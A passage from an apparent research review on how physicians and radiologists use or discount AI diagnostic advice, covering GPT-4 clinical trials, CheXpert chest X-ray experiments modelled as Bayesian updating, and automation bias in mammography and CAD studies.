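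Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, found a similar level of uptake. They had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose 40 rare diseases alone, then showed them Claude Sonnet 4.5's diagnoses. The physicians corrected 435 of their 872 wrong first answers. Up to 168 of those wrong answers were on the four cases that Claude also got wrong, so physicians followed correct advice in between 50% and 62% of the cases where they needed it. No one changed a right answer to a wrong one, but they had few chances to, because most of them had already missed the four cases that Claude got wrong.

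Physicians in both studies often kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one. Some physicians in the 2023 trial probably did the same, although no one has shown how many.

### A rubric that rewards thoroughness

Under the rubric, findings for and against each diagnosis account for 12 of the 19 points, and a blank earns nothing. A physician who names three plausible diagnoses, supports each one fully, reaches the right final diagnosis and plans the right tests, but lists no opposing findings, scores 13 out of 19, or 68%. Filling them in would raise the score to 100% without changing the patient's care.

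The six missing points are more than the difference between GPT-4's median and the control group's, which is about 3.4 points. A language model can easily fill in every box, while a physician with nine minutes may leave some empty. Some of GPT-4's advantage could therefore come from more complete answers rather than better diagnosis, and physicians who took its diagnosis but didn't copy out its reasoning would have gained little.

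### The same model helped with management decisions

While the diagnosis trial was under way, some of the same researchers began another trial with GPT-4. Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested management decisions, such as which treatment to start or whether to order a biopsy. They gave 92 physicians five cases and revealed the information in stages.

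Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those with only their usual resources. The adjusted gain was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the assisted physicians.

Longer answers scored higher in this trial, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain from GPT-4 fell to 3.7 points but remained statistically significant. This suggests that thoroughness inflates scores, but also that GPT-4 improved the content. The rubric did not penalize wrong answers, so the scores would not fully reflect the harm from following bad advice. A separate check for potentially harmful answers found similar rates in the two groups.

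Physicians' gains in the management trial were not due to a greater liking for GPT-4. The physicians Siden and colleagues interviewed generally disliked its management answers because they were too broad, and said they relied more on their own experience. Participants in the management trial also skipped the chatbot more often than those in the diagnosis trial, with two to five of them not using it on each case.

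The difference between the two trials may be partly due to chance. Their gains of 2 and 6.5 points have overlapping confidence intervals, and with samples of this size a gap of 4.5 points could easily arise even if the true benefit were the same. The scores also come from different rubrics, so the comparison is rough.

### Putting the AI's analysis into the workflow

Everett and colleagues tried to fix how physicians interacted with the model. A year after the diagnosis trial, they gave 70 physicians the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the case, so nobody had to work out what to ask.

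In the AI-first group, physicians saw GPT-4's analysis before writing their answers. In the AI-second group, they answered with their usual resources and then pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently, then list the points where it and the physician agreed or disagreed and comment on them.

The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 89.5%, close to its 92% in the earlier trial, so a better model does not explain the gain.

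Everett and colleagues had no separate control group, so the 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. That group's 7-point gain therefore includes any benefit from a second look at the case. The AI-first group's 10-point gain is better evidence because it compares different, randomly assigned physicians. Physicians who know that help is coming may still put less effort into a first answer. In the nephrology trial, the AI group's first answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 37% for the control group. This was probably a small problem in Everett's trial, since 75% is almost exactly what the control group scored in 2023.

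The gain came partly from better decisions, not just from filling in more boxes. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These decisions were worth 4 points, and the average score on them rose by about 0.6 points. The total gain was about 1.3 points per case, so they accounted for nearly half of it.

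These changes are still not follow rates, because they don't show whether GPT-4's advice was right in each case. In the AI-second group, the advice was also less independent than planned, which gave physicians less to accept or reject. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of GPT-4's replies with the physicians' first answers. GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, but in only 3% of matched AI-first cases, where it had not seen the physician's answers.

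The physicians also differed, with 39% using a language model every week in this trial compared with 16% in the 2023 trial. The new workflow, the demonstration and greater experience may all have contributed, and the trial can't separate their effects.

### Trained physicians in Pakistan

The largest reported gain comes from a trial in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, taught 60 physicians about AI, including what language models can and can't do, then randomly assigned some to use a language model alongside their usual resources. The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2).

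The trial did not test the effect of training, because both groups had it, although Qazi and colleagues conclude that the result underscores the need for AI education. The 27.5-point difference measures the effect of having the model, and an untrained group with the same access might have gained less or just as much. The physicians without the model also scored far below the 74% in the US trial, which left much more room for improvement. The model alone still scored 11.5 points above the physicians who used it.

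### A copilot that listened to the consultation

In the trials so far, physicians read finished case descriptions. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, instead had 13 family doctors in Madrid question simulated patients by voice. In a random selection of 260 consultations, a system based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the system.

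The doctors' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). This probably overstates the benefit in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose hard cases and did not let doctors look anything up.

The copilot also produced suggestions during the other consultations, but the doctors couldn't see them. Cusacovich and colleagues could therefore compare how often doctors reached the same diagnosis as the AI with and without seeing its suggestion.

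| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed with a right suggestion | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Doctor agreed with a wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The bottom row suggests over-reliance. Doctors agreed with wrong suggestions 57% of the time when they could see them and 40% of the time when they could not, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Not all of the 57% should count as over-reliance, since doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion.

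Doctors may have been somewhat selective in accepting GPT-4's suggestions. Of those who would otherwise have disagreed, about half seem to have switched to the suggestion when it was right and about 28% when it was wrong. Seeing the suggestion still raised overall agreement by similar amounts, about 18 points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong, because doctors already agreed with most of the right suggestions and fewer were left to persuade. The estimate assumes that seeing a suggestion never led a doctor to reject one they would otherwise have agreed with, and it rests on so few consultations that the true rates could be equal.

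### Why fixed resistance does not fit

If experts had a fixed resistance to AI advice, physicians would get a similarly small part of the available benefit in every trial. A rough check is to calculate, for each trial, how much of the gap between unaided physicians and the model alone closed when physicians used the model.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
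| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 13% |
| Management trial | 36% | 43% | 44% | 89% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 57% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

The shares use adjusted differences where the researchers published them, and the 83% for the model in Pakistan is inferred from its 11.5-point lead. The rubrics and physicians differ between trials, and the shares have wide margins of error. Even so, a constant reluctance is unlikely to explain a range from 13% to 89%. The two extremes come from trials that began within days of each other, used the same model and recruited similar US physicians, so a change in physicians' attitudes over time can't explain the difference either.

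The 2024 result is best treated as evidence of how physicians with little experience of chatbots performed when given one without instructions. It no longer describes how physicians in general perform with a language model. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025, and no one seems to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model.

Better scores on written cases may not mean better results for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where only some clinical officers had help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had this help and 2.0% of the other patients, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Failures were so rare in both groups that the model could have lowered the rate only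 slightly, and the result does not show whether the officers followed its advice.

Physicians still under-use good advice, as the 93 uncorrected answers in the nephrology trial show. But the gains don't show that physicians have learned to tell good advice from bad. The models were right most of the time on these cases, so a physician who accepted everything would also have scored well. Physicians with AI didn't score higher than the model alone in any of the trials in the table. Qazi's group later planted errors in a model's advice, and even physicians with AI training often accepted them.

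## Radiologists who gave accurate AI readings too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The AI's prediction appeared on the screen as a number next to the X-ray. In the 2023 trial of GPT-4, by contrast, it was unclear whether physicians had rejected good advice or never seen it. The radiologists moved toward the AI's predictions, but on average they became no more accurate.

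Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (automation neglect). They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray (signal dependence neglect). Automation neglect explains why the radiologists gained so little from the AI, but not why seeing its prediction made some of their readings worse.

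### The experiment

The cases came from the records of 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, and about 60% had used AI tools before.

Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays alone, with CheXpert's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the image, so only the radiologists could use the history.

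For each condition, the radiologists used a slider to report the probability that the patient had it, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (which includes an enlarged heart).

Different groups of radiologists read the cases in different arrangements.

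| Radiologists | Readings by each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | A different set of 15 patients with each of the four combinations of information |
| 33 | 240 | The same 60 patients with all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 100 | The same 50 patients twice, first without AI and then with it |

The largest group never saw a patient twice, so memory could not affect their readings. The other two groups read the same patients with and without AI, which shows how the AI changed each radiologist's judgement of the same patient. These pairs of readings resemble the first and final estimates in a judge-advisor experiment.

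Agarwal and colleagues judged the readings against those of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, who read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of the specialists' five probabilities was above 50%.

The radiologists had good reason to take CheXpert seriously. Before starting, they read how its performance compared with that of other radiologists, looked at 50 example cases with its predictions and had to pass a comprehension test. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate.

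### Better predictions, but no average gain

Agarwal and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to compare CheXpert with the radiologists. The area is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with a radiologist's unaided reading scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that CheXpert's predictions lacked.

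Without AI, the radiologists' probabilities differed from CheXpert's by 21 percentage points on average. Seeing its predictions closed 18.3% of that gap. However, their average distance from the panel's verdict was 22.6 points without AI and about 0.3 points higher with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinical history reduced that distance by 4%, so the radiologists could benefit from some kinds of extra information.

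On average, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Radiologists who saw CheXpert's prediction became more accurate when the predicted probability of a condition was below 20%. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about follow-up.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI helped radiologists who were uncertain on their own and hurt those who were confident that a condition was absent. This is weaker evidence because chance would produce some of this pattern. A radiologist who reports 50% is 50 points from the verdict either way, so a second reading will usually look better even without AI. A radiologist who reports 2% for a healthy patient has almost no room to improve. Sorting cases by CheXpert's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction doesn't depend on how the radiologist happened to read the X-ray the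 first time.

### Updating in log-odds

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian, someone who gives every piece of evidence the correct weight. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. A Bayesian multiplies the two:

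new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each term can then have its own weight:

log(reported odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

For an ideal Bayesian, b and d both equal 1. A radiologist shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger. In the best-fitting version of the model, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88.

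Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of airspace opacity (odds of 0.25), and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, her odds are 0.25^0.88 × 9^0.26 ≈ 0.52, a probability of 34%.

The weight b differs from weight of advice. If about 15% of patients have the condition, as in this experiment, a well-calibrated AI with evidence of this strength would report about 61%. The correct answer of 69% is higher than both the AI's figure and the radiologist's, because each is based on separate evidence that raises the probability above 15%. Someone who adopted the AI's figure in full would have a weight of advice of 1 but would still underestimate the probability.

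### When both readings come from the same X-ray

The 69% is correct only if the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, and in this experiment it was not. A misleading shadow on an X-ray can raise both the radiologist's estimate and the AI's, and even among patients without the condition, radiologists working alone tended to report higher probabilities on the X-rays where CheXpert's predictions were higher.

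The correct answer therefore depends on how much the AI's prediction adds to what the radiologist has already seen. In the example, a radiologist who ignores the overlap reports 34% whatever the prediction really adds:

| Likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, given what she has already seen | Correct probability | Her report |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (no overlap) | 69% | 34% |
| 3 | 43% | 34% |
| 2 | 33% | 34% |
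| 1 (nothing new) | 20% | 34% |
| 0.5 (evidence against the condition) | 11% | 34% |

A prediction could be nine times as common among patients with a condition as among patients without it and still count as evidence against the condition. Suppose the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow, and the AI usually gives a very high probability when a shadow like this is a real opacity. A moderate prediction then suggests that the shadow is harmless, even though most patients get a lower one.

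The table also shows why trusting AI more doesn't always help. If the radiologist gave the AI's evidence full weight but still ignored the overlap, she would report 69% in every row, which would be right when there was no overlap but badly wrong when the AI added nothing new. Giving the AI's evidence low weight makes her less accurate in the first row than full weight would, but more accurate in the last two.

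### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing the AI's evidence never makes a radiologist's decisions worse, on average, if her only mistake is to underweight it. She recommends follow-up when the probability she assigns to disease is above some cut-off. From the radiologists' recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which implies a cut-off of one third.

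If the radiologist allows for the overlap but gives the remaining evidence too little weight, she moves her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. If she starts at 20% and crosses the cut-off, someone who gave the evidence its full weight would have crossed it too, so the evidence supports every change she makes to her decision. She misses some changes she should make, but in those cases she decides as she would have without AI.

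Other mistakes can make her decisions worse. Suppose the AI's prediction adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise her estimate from 20% to 27%. If she gives it double weight, she reaches 36% and recommends an unnecessary follow-up. She can also do this if she ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own. If the prediction adds nothing new, she should stay at 20%, but in the example she reports 34% and crosses the cut-off.

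Underweighting alone therefore can't explain why radiologists did worse when CheXpert was uncertain. Overweighting can't explain it either, because the estimated weight on the AI's evidence was low. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from signal dependence neglect.

The proof requires the radiologist to give her own evidence full weight, which would be 1, and the estimate of 0.88 is slightly but clearly below that. A weight of 0.88 moves every reported probability a little toward 50%, so 10% becomes about 13% even when the AI adds nothing. This could account for some of the measured loss in accuracy, but it would rarely change a decision. With a cut-off of one third and an uninformative prediction, it would change the decision only for radiologists who started between about 31% and 33%.

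### How well the explanation fits

Agarwal and colleagues estimated three versions of the model, which differ in how much of the overlap radiologists are assumed to take into account. A lower misfit score means a better fit to the data.

| What radiologists allow for | Weight on the AI's evidence | Weight on their own | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Overlap on the condition in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
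| Overlap across all the conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

Statistical tests strongly favoured the version in which radiologists ignore the overlap. All three versions show automation neglect, but its size depends on the version, since the weight on the AI's evidence is twice as high in the last one.

When CheXpert's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their probabilities on average, although an ideal Bayesian would have lowered them. The version without overlap also reproduces this pattern, which the other explanations get wrong.

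Radiologists lowered their probabilities when CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent, and most of the benefit came from these cases. Agarwal and colleagues therefore reject the simpler explanation that fear of lawsuits makes radiologists willing to raise a probability after seeing the AI's prediction but not to lower it.

The model predicts the direction of the effects better than their size. Agarwal and colleagues used the theory to sort the unaided readings into those where AI should help a radiologist who ignores overlap, those where it should hurt her, and those where it could do either.

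| Expected effect of AI | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Could do either | 52.4% | +3.2 points | +0.1 points |
| Hurts | 22.5% | +4.2 points | +2.3 points |

The predicted and actual changes have the same sign, but the actual changes are much larger, especially where AI helped. Some of the difference may again be due to chance, because the sorting depends on each radiologist's unaided reading. The evidence is fairly strong that radiologists neglect overlap, but weaker that this neglect accounts for all of the harm.

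### Neither ignoring the AI nor filtering it

The radiologists changed their reports in response to CheXpert, so these results don't support the claim that experts ignore AI. Their errors were partly in how much they changed their reports and partly in when. When CheXpert's readings were in the middle of its range, the radiologists would have done better to respond less, or in the opposite direction.

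The model gives every AI prediction the same weight, so it can't show whether the radiologists' resistance was selective. A secondary analysis of the same experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues cite and helped write, has more direct evidence. When CheXpert's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the prediction was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by about 17 points (95% interval 9 to 24).

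If the radiologists had been good at spotting bad predictions, they would have moved very little toward the worst ones. A radiologist can be at most 100 points away from the AI, so an increase of 17 points means that they moved at least a sixth of the way, close to the 18.3% of the gap that they closed overall. Errors this large were rare, with only 371 readings, and the analysis covered more conditions than the main results. Still, the pattern looks much more like discounting the AI's predictions across the board than singling out the bad ones.

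Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. When CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. Radiologists did better without seeing its prediction when the probability was intermediate. For airspace opacity, they calculate that if a missed diagnosis is considered harmful enough, the best policy uses a radiologist in 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction.

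### Experience did not predict who benefited

Only 48% of the radiologists became more accurate on average with AI. The less experienced ones could plausibly gain the most, because they have the most to learn from a good prediction, but so could the veterans, because they can tell when to overrule it.

The secondary analysis, which covered 140 of the radiologists, supported neither idea. Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who benefited.

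Radiologists' unaided accuracy did not significantly predict how much they gained from AI when the researchers measured the two on separate cases. When the researchers used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, but this was a statistical illusion. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases will look weak, and she will also seem to benefit from AI when her luck returns to normal.

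Knowing one's own ability may be more useful than experience. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin (2026), who found that radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI.

### A panel is not the truth

The most serious objection to the experiment is that nobody knows which patients had the conditions. The five specialists whose average assessment served as the standard could all have made the same mistake, and on about 27% of the judgements their average was too close to 50% to show clearly whether the condition was present.

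Agarwal and colleagues reply that a better standard is rarely available. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only with imaging, surgery or an autopsy, and they tend to order further tests only for patients who already seem ill. Patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the shared opinion of several experienced specialists. Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the analysis with different standards, including the average judgement of the other radiologists in the experiment.

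| Standard | Share of radiologists less accurate than CheXpert | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Panel average above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.3 points |
| Panel average above 30% | 78% | −0.1 points |
| Only cases where the panel was clear | 61% | +0.7 points |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.8 points |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 points |

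The finding that AI brought no meaningful gain holds under all of these standards, but the finding that CheXpert was better than most radiologists depends on which one is used. If the other participants are the standard, CheXpert was slightly worse than the typical radiologist, and giving its predictions little weight would be easier to defend. However, this standard favours the radiologists if they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The panel's more specialised training is a good reason to prefer it as the standard, though the 78% is less certain than it looks.

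Another problem is that Agarwal and colleagues' measure of error favors confident answers. Suppose 30% of a group of patients have a condition. A radiologist who honestly reports 30% for each of them has an average error of 42 points, while one who reports 0% for everybody has an average error of 30. An AI that made radiologists appropriately less certain could therefore seem to make them less accurate.

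Agarwal and colleagues largely avoided this problem when they used the panel's average probability as the standard instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Measured this way, AI reduced the average error by 0.6 points, a small benefit rather than none. The losses with uncertain predictions probably don't come only from the measure, because radiologists also made more wrong follow-up decisions in those cases.

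### An old model and an unplanned test

CheXpert was also an academic system from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues say that it resembles the commercial products that followed, but they leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of AI, such as generative models. Radiologists would lose more accuracy by underweighting a more accurate AI, and such an AI would probably give fewer of the uncertain predictions that did harm. An AI that explained its reasoning might also help radiologists see where its evidence overlapped with theirs. CheXpert gave only probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether they would use such explanations well.

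Agarwal and colleagues did not include the comparison between versions of the updating model in the plan they registered before the experiment. Researchers who choose their tests after seeing the data have more chances to find a version that fits. However, Agarwal and colleagues report that the same version fits best when they include all the conditions for which CheXpert made predictions. An earlier version of the paper, a working paper without peer review (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), used a different machine-learning method for one step of the estimation and reached the same conclusion. A new experiment designed to test for signal dependence neglect would be better evidence than either check.

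The objection that the radiologists made too little effort is less convincing. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally diagnosed the patients, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### A second test with prostate scans

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight practising radiologists from the US, Turkey and Italy to each check 75 prostate MRI scans for clinically significant cancer. Biopsies had established the correct diagnosis for each scan. The radiologists gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's yes-or-no answer with any suspicious area outlined, and then gave a final diagnosis.

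The radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with AI, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. The gap between the AI and the assisted radiologists was not statistically significant in this study, but it was in a follow-up with 100 scans, where the AI was right 76.0% of the time and the assisted radiologists 69.6%.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 20.4% of disagreements, which they call under-reliance. Their detailed counts also make it possible to calculate the two follow rates:

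| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 109 | 72 |
| Radiologist switched to the AI's answer | 29 (27%) | 8 (11%) |
| Radiologist kept her own answer | 80 (73%) | 64 (89%) |

The radiologists followed right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. In signal detection terms, their d′ was about 0.6 and their threshold about 0.9, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong but were very reluctant to follow either. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ten datasets, with slightly less ability and slightly less reluctance.

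If the radiologists had switched to the AI's answer in a random 20.4% of the 181 disagreements, they would have got about 80 right. They got 93 right, so their selectivity added about 13 correct diagnoses. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have given them 109, so their reluctance lost them more correct diagnoses than their selectivity gained.

These follow rates are less certain than they would be if the 181 disagreements were independent. The disagreements come from eight people looking at the same 75 scans, and the AI was wrong on only 23 of those scans. A few scans with easily seen AI mistakes could account for much of the apparent selectivity.

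Chen and colleagues then tried to reduce this reluctance. At least a month later, they showed each radiologist her own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and how often her changes of mind had been right. They also showed her the AI's reading at the start of each case instead of after she had made a first diagnosis. The radiologists showed no sign of improvement on the 50 scans that appeared in both studies. They were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% before.

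The radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often in the follow-up study, in 78.4% of cases compared with 75.5%. The cause of this increase is hard to identify because Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and the new order together, and half of the scans were new. When the radiologists overruled the AI, they were right only 35% of the time. That is still better than the AI's error rate of 24%, which is how often they could expect to be right if they overruled it at random.

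Seeing the figures didn't improve the radiologists' opinion of the AI either. They rated its accuracy an average of 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second. Some said it missed lesions in one part of the prostate and raised false alarms in healthy tissue. Such specific complaints could be a basis for selective resistance. In the first study, however, the radiologists rejected only 64 of the AI's 184 wrong answers, mainly because in 112 cases they had made the same mistake before seeing its answer. They seldom switched from a right answer to a wrong one, whereas radiologists in an experiment with mammograms often followed wrong AI readings.

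## Radiologists who followed wrong AI readings

The radiologists who read chest X-rays and prostate scans gave too little weight to an AI that was usually right. Radiologists reading mammograms seem to have made the opposite mistake. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to probable cancer and helps determine what happens to the patient next.

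Each mammogram came with a category supposedly chosen by an AI, but there was no working AI, and the researchers had set the categories in advance. The suggested categories were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The groups were small, especially the most experienced one, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

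| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues conclude that radiologists at every level of experience are prone to automation bias. But each group also made the opposite error, choosing a different category about a fifth of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. Over the 40 test mammograms, the three groups scored roughly 62%, 64% and 71%, from least to most experienced. The two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, which would have scored 70%.

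### Whether experience made them more selective

The very experienced radiologists seem to have been more selective than the others. All three groups agreed with correct AI suggestions about equally often, but the very experienced group agreed with wrong ones much less often. If they had been more reluctant to take advice in general, they would probably have agreed less often with correct suggestions too.

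However, a radiologist can agree with a right suggestion without following it, because she may have reached the same category by herself. Suppose that she would be right without help in a share p of cases, and that she switches to the suggestion in a share f of disagreements, whatever its quality. Then

correct when the suggestion is right = p + (1 − p)f

correct when the suggestion is wrong = p(1 − f)

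The difference between the two is f. For the very experienced group, f is 82.3 − 45.5, or about 37%, which makes p about 72%. The same calculation gives an f of 60% and a p of 49% for the inexperienced group, and 57% for both in the moderately experienced group. Radiologists unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones could therefore have produced the whole table, if the more experienced ones were better at reading mammograms and less inclined to switch.

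They could also have been highly selective. If the two follow rates can differ, the answer for the very experienced group depends on how accurate they would have been without any suggestions:

| Accuracy without suggestions | Followed right suggestions | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 9% |
| 60% | 56% | 24% |
| 72% | 37% | 37% |
| 80% | 12% | 43% |

These calculations assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were as hard to read as the others. If they were harder, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway, and the suggestions would account for less of the fall.

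Settling both questions would require the same radiologists to read the same mammograms without suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues did not include this comparison, a limitation they acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They found that suggestions that were too high on the scale swayed inexperienced radiologists more than the other groups. But this finding also concerns only wrong advice, so it can't show whether the other groups resisted selectively or followed all advice less.

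### Radiologists tested with and without AI

Two later studies do include a comparison with unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans. Each read every scan with and without a commercial AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI gave at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

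At the places where the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings without AI that there was none. With AI, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

This is better evidence of resistance to wrong advice, but it doesn't show that the very experienced radiologists were selective. They found 94% of the aneurysms without AI, missing about 2 in 36 readings, so they had almost no corrections to accept. The inexperienced radiologists found 69% without AI and all of them with it, which is consistent with a general tendency to believe the AI. To measure whether experts are selective, researchers need some cases that the experts get wrong on their own.

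The other study had harder cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham experiment, published in July 2026, in which ten readers assessed mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. An eye tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47, so the readers may have searched a little less thoroughly.

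The readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy women for whom it gave false alarms, correctly clearing them 39% of the time, compared with 21% without it. The AI gave each marked area a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured the readers even though the researchers counted those marks as false alarms. On one healthy woman's mammogram, for example, the AI scored its marks at 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers found something suspicious on that mammogram without AI, but only two did with it.

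Another explanation is that the readers became less willing to send anyone for further tests in the second round, which would also lower sensitivity and clear more healthy women. Everyone read without AI first, so the order could have contributed to both changes. If the order did contribute, sensitivity should also have fallen on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly.

Such a tool may still help radiologists overall, even though they did worse on the cancers it missed. This study was designed to examine the AI's errors, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, an unusually high proportion. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers who were given similar suspicion scores for 150 women's mammograms distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better on average than they did alone.

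### Computer-aided detection in the 2000s

Researchers had seen this pattern two decades earlier with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In a British trial, 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. They were to study the films as usual before looking at the marks. On average, CAD made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests.

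The program missed too few cancers in that trial to show how people respond when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, only 10 of which the program had marked correctly (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). Twenty readers from the trial saw these cases with CAD and caught 52% of the cancers. Because this was so low, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, who caught 68%.

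| Share of correct decisions | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 46% | 21% |
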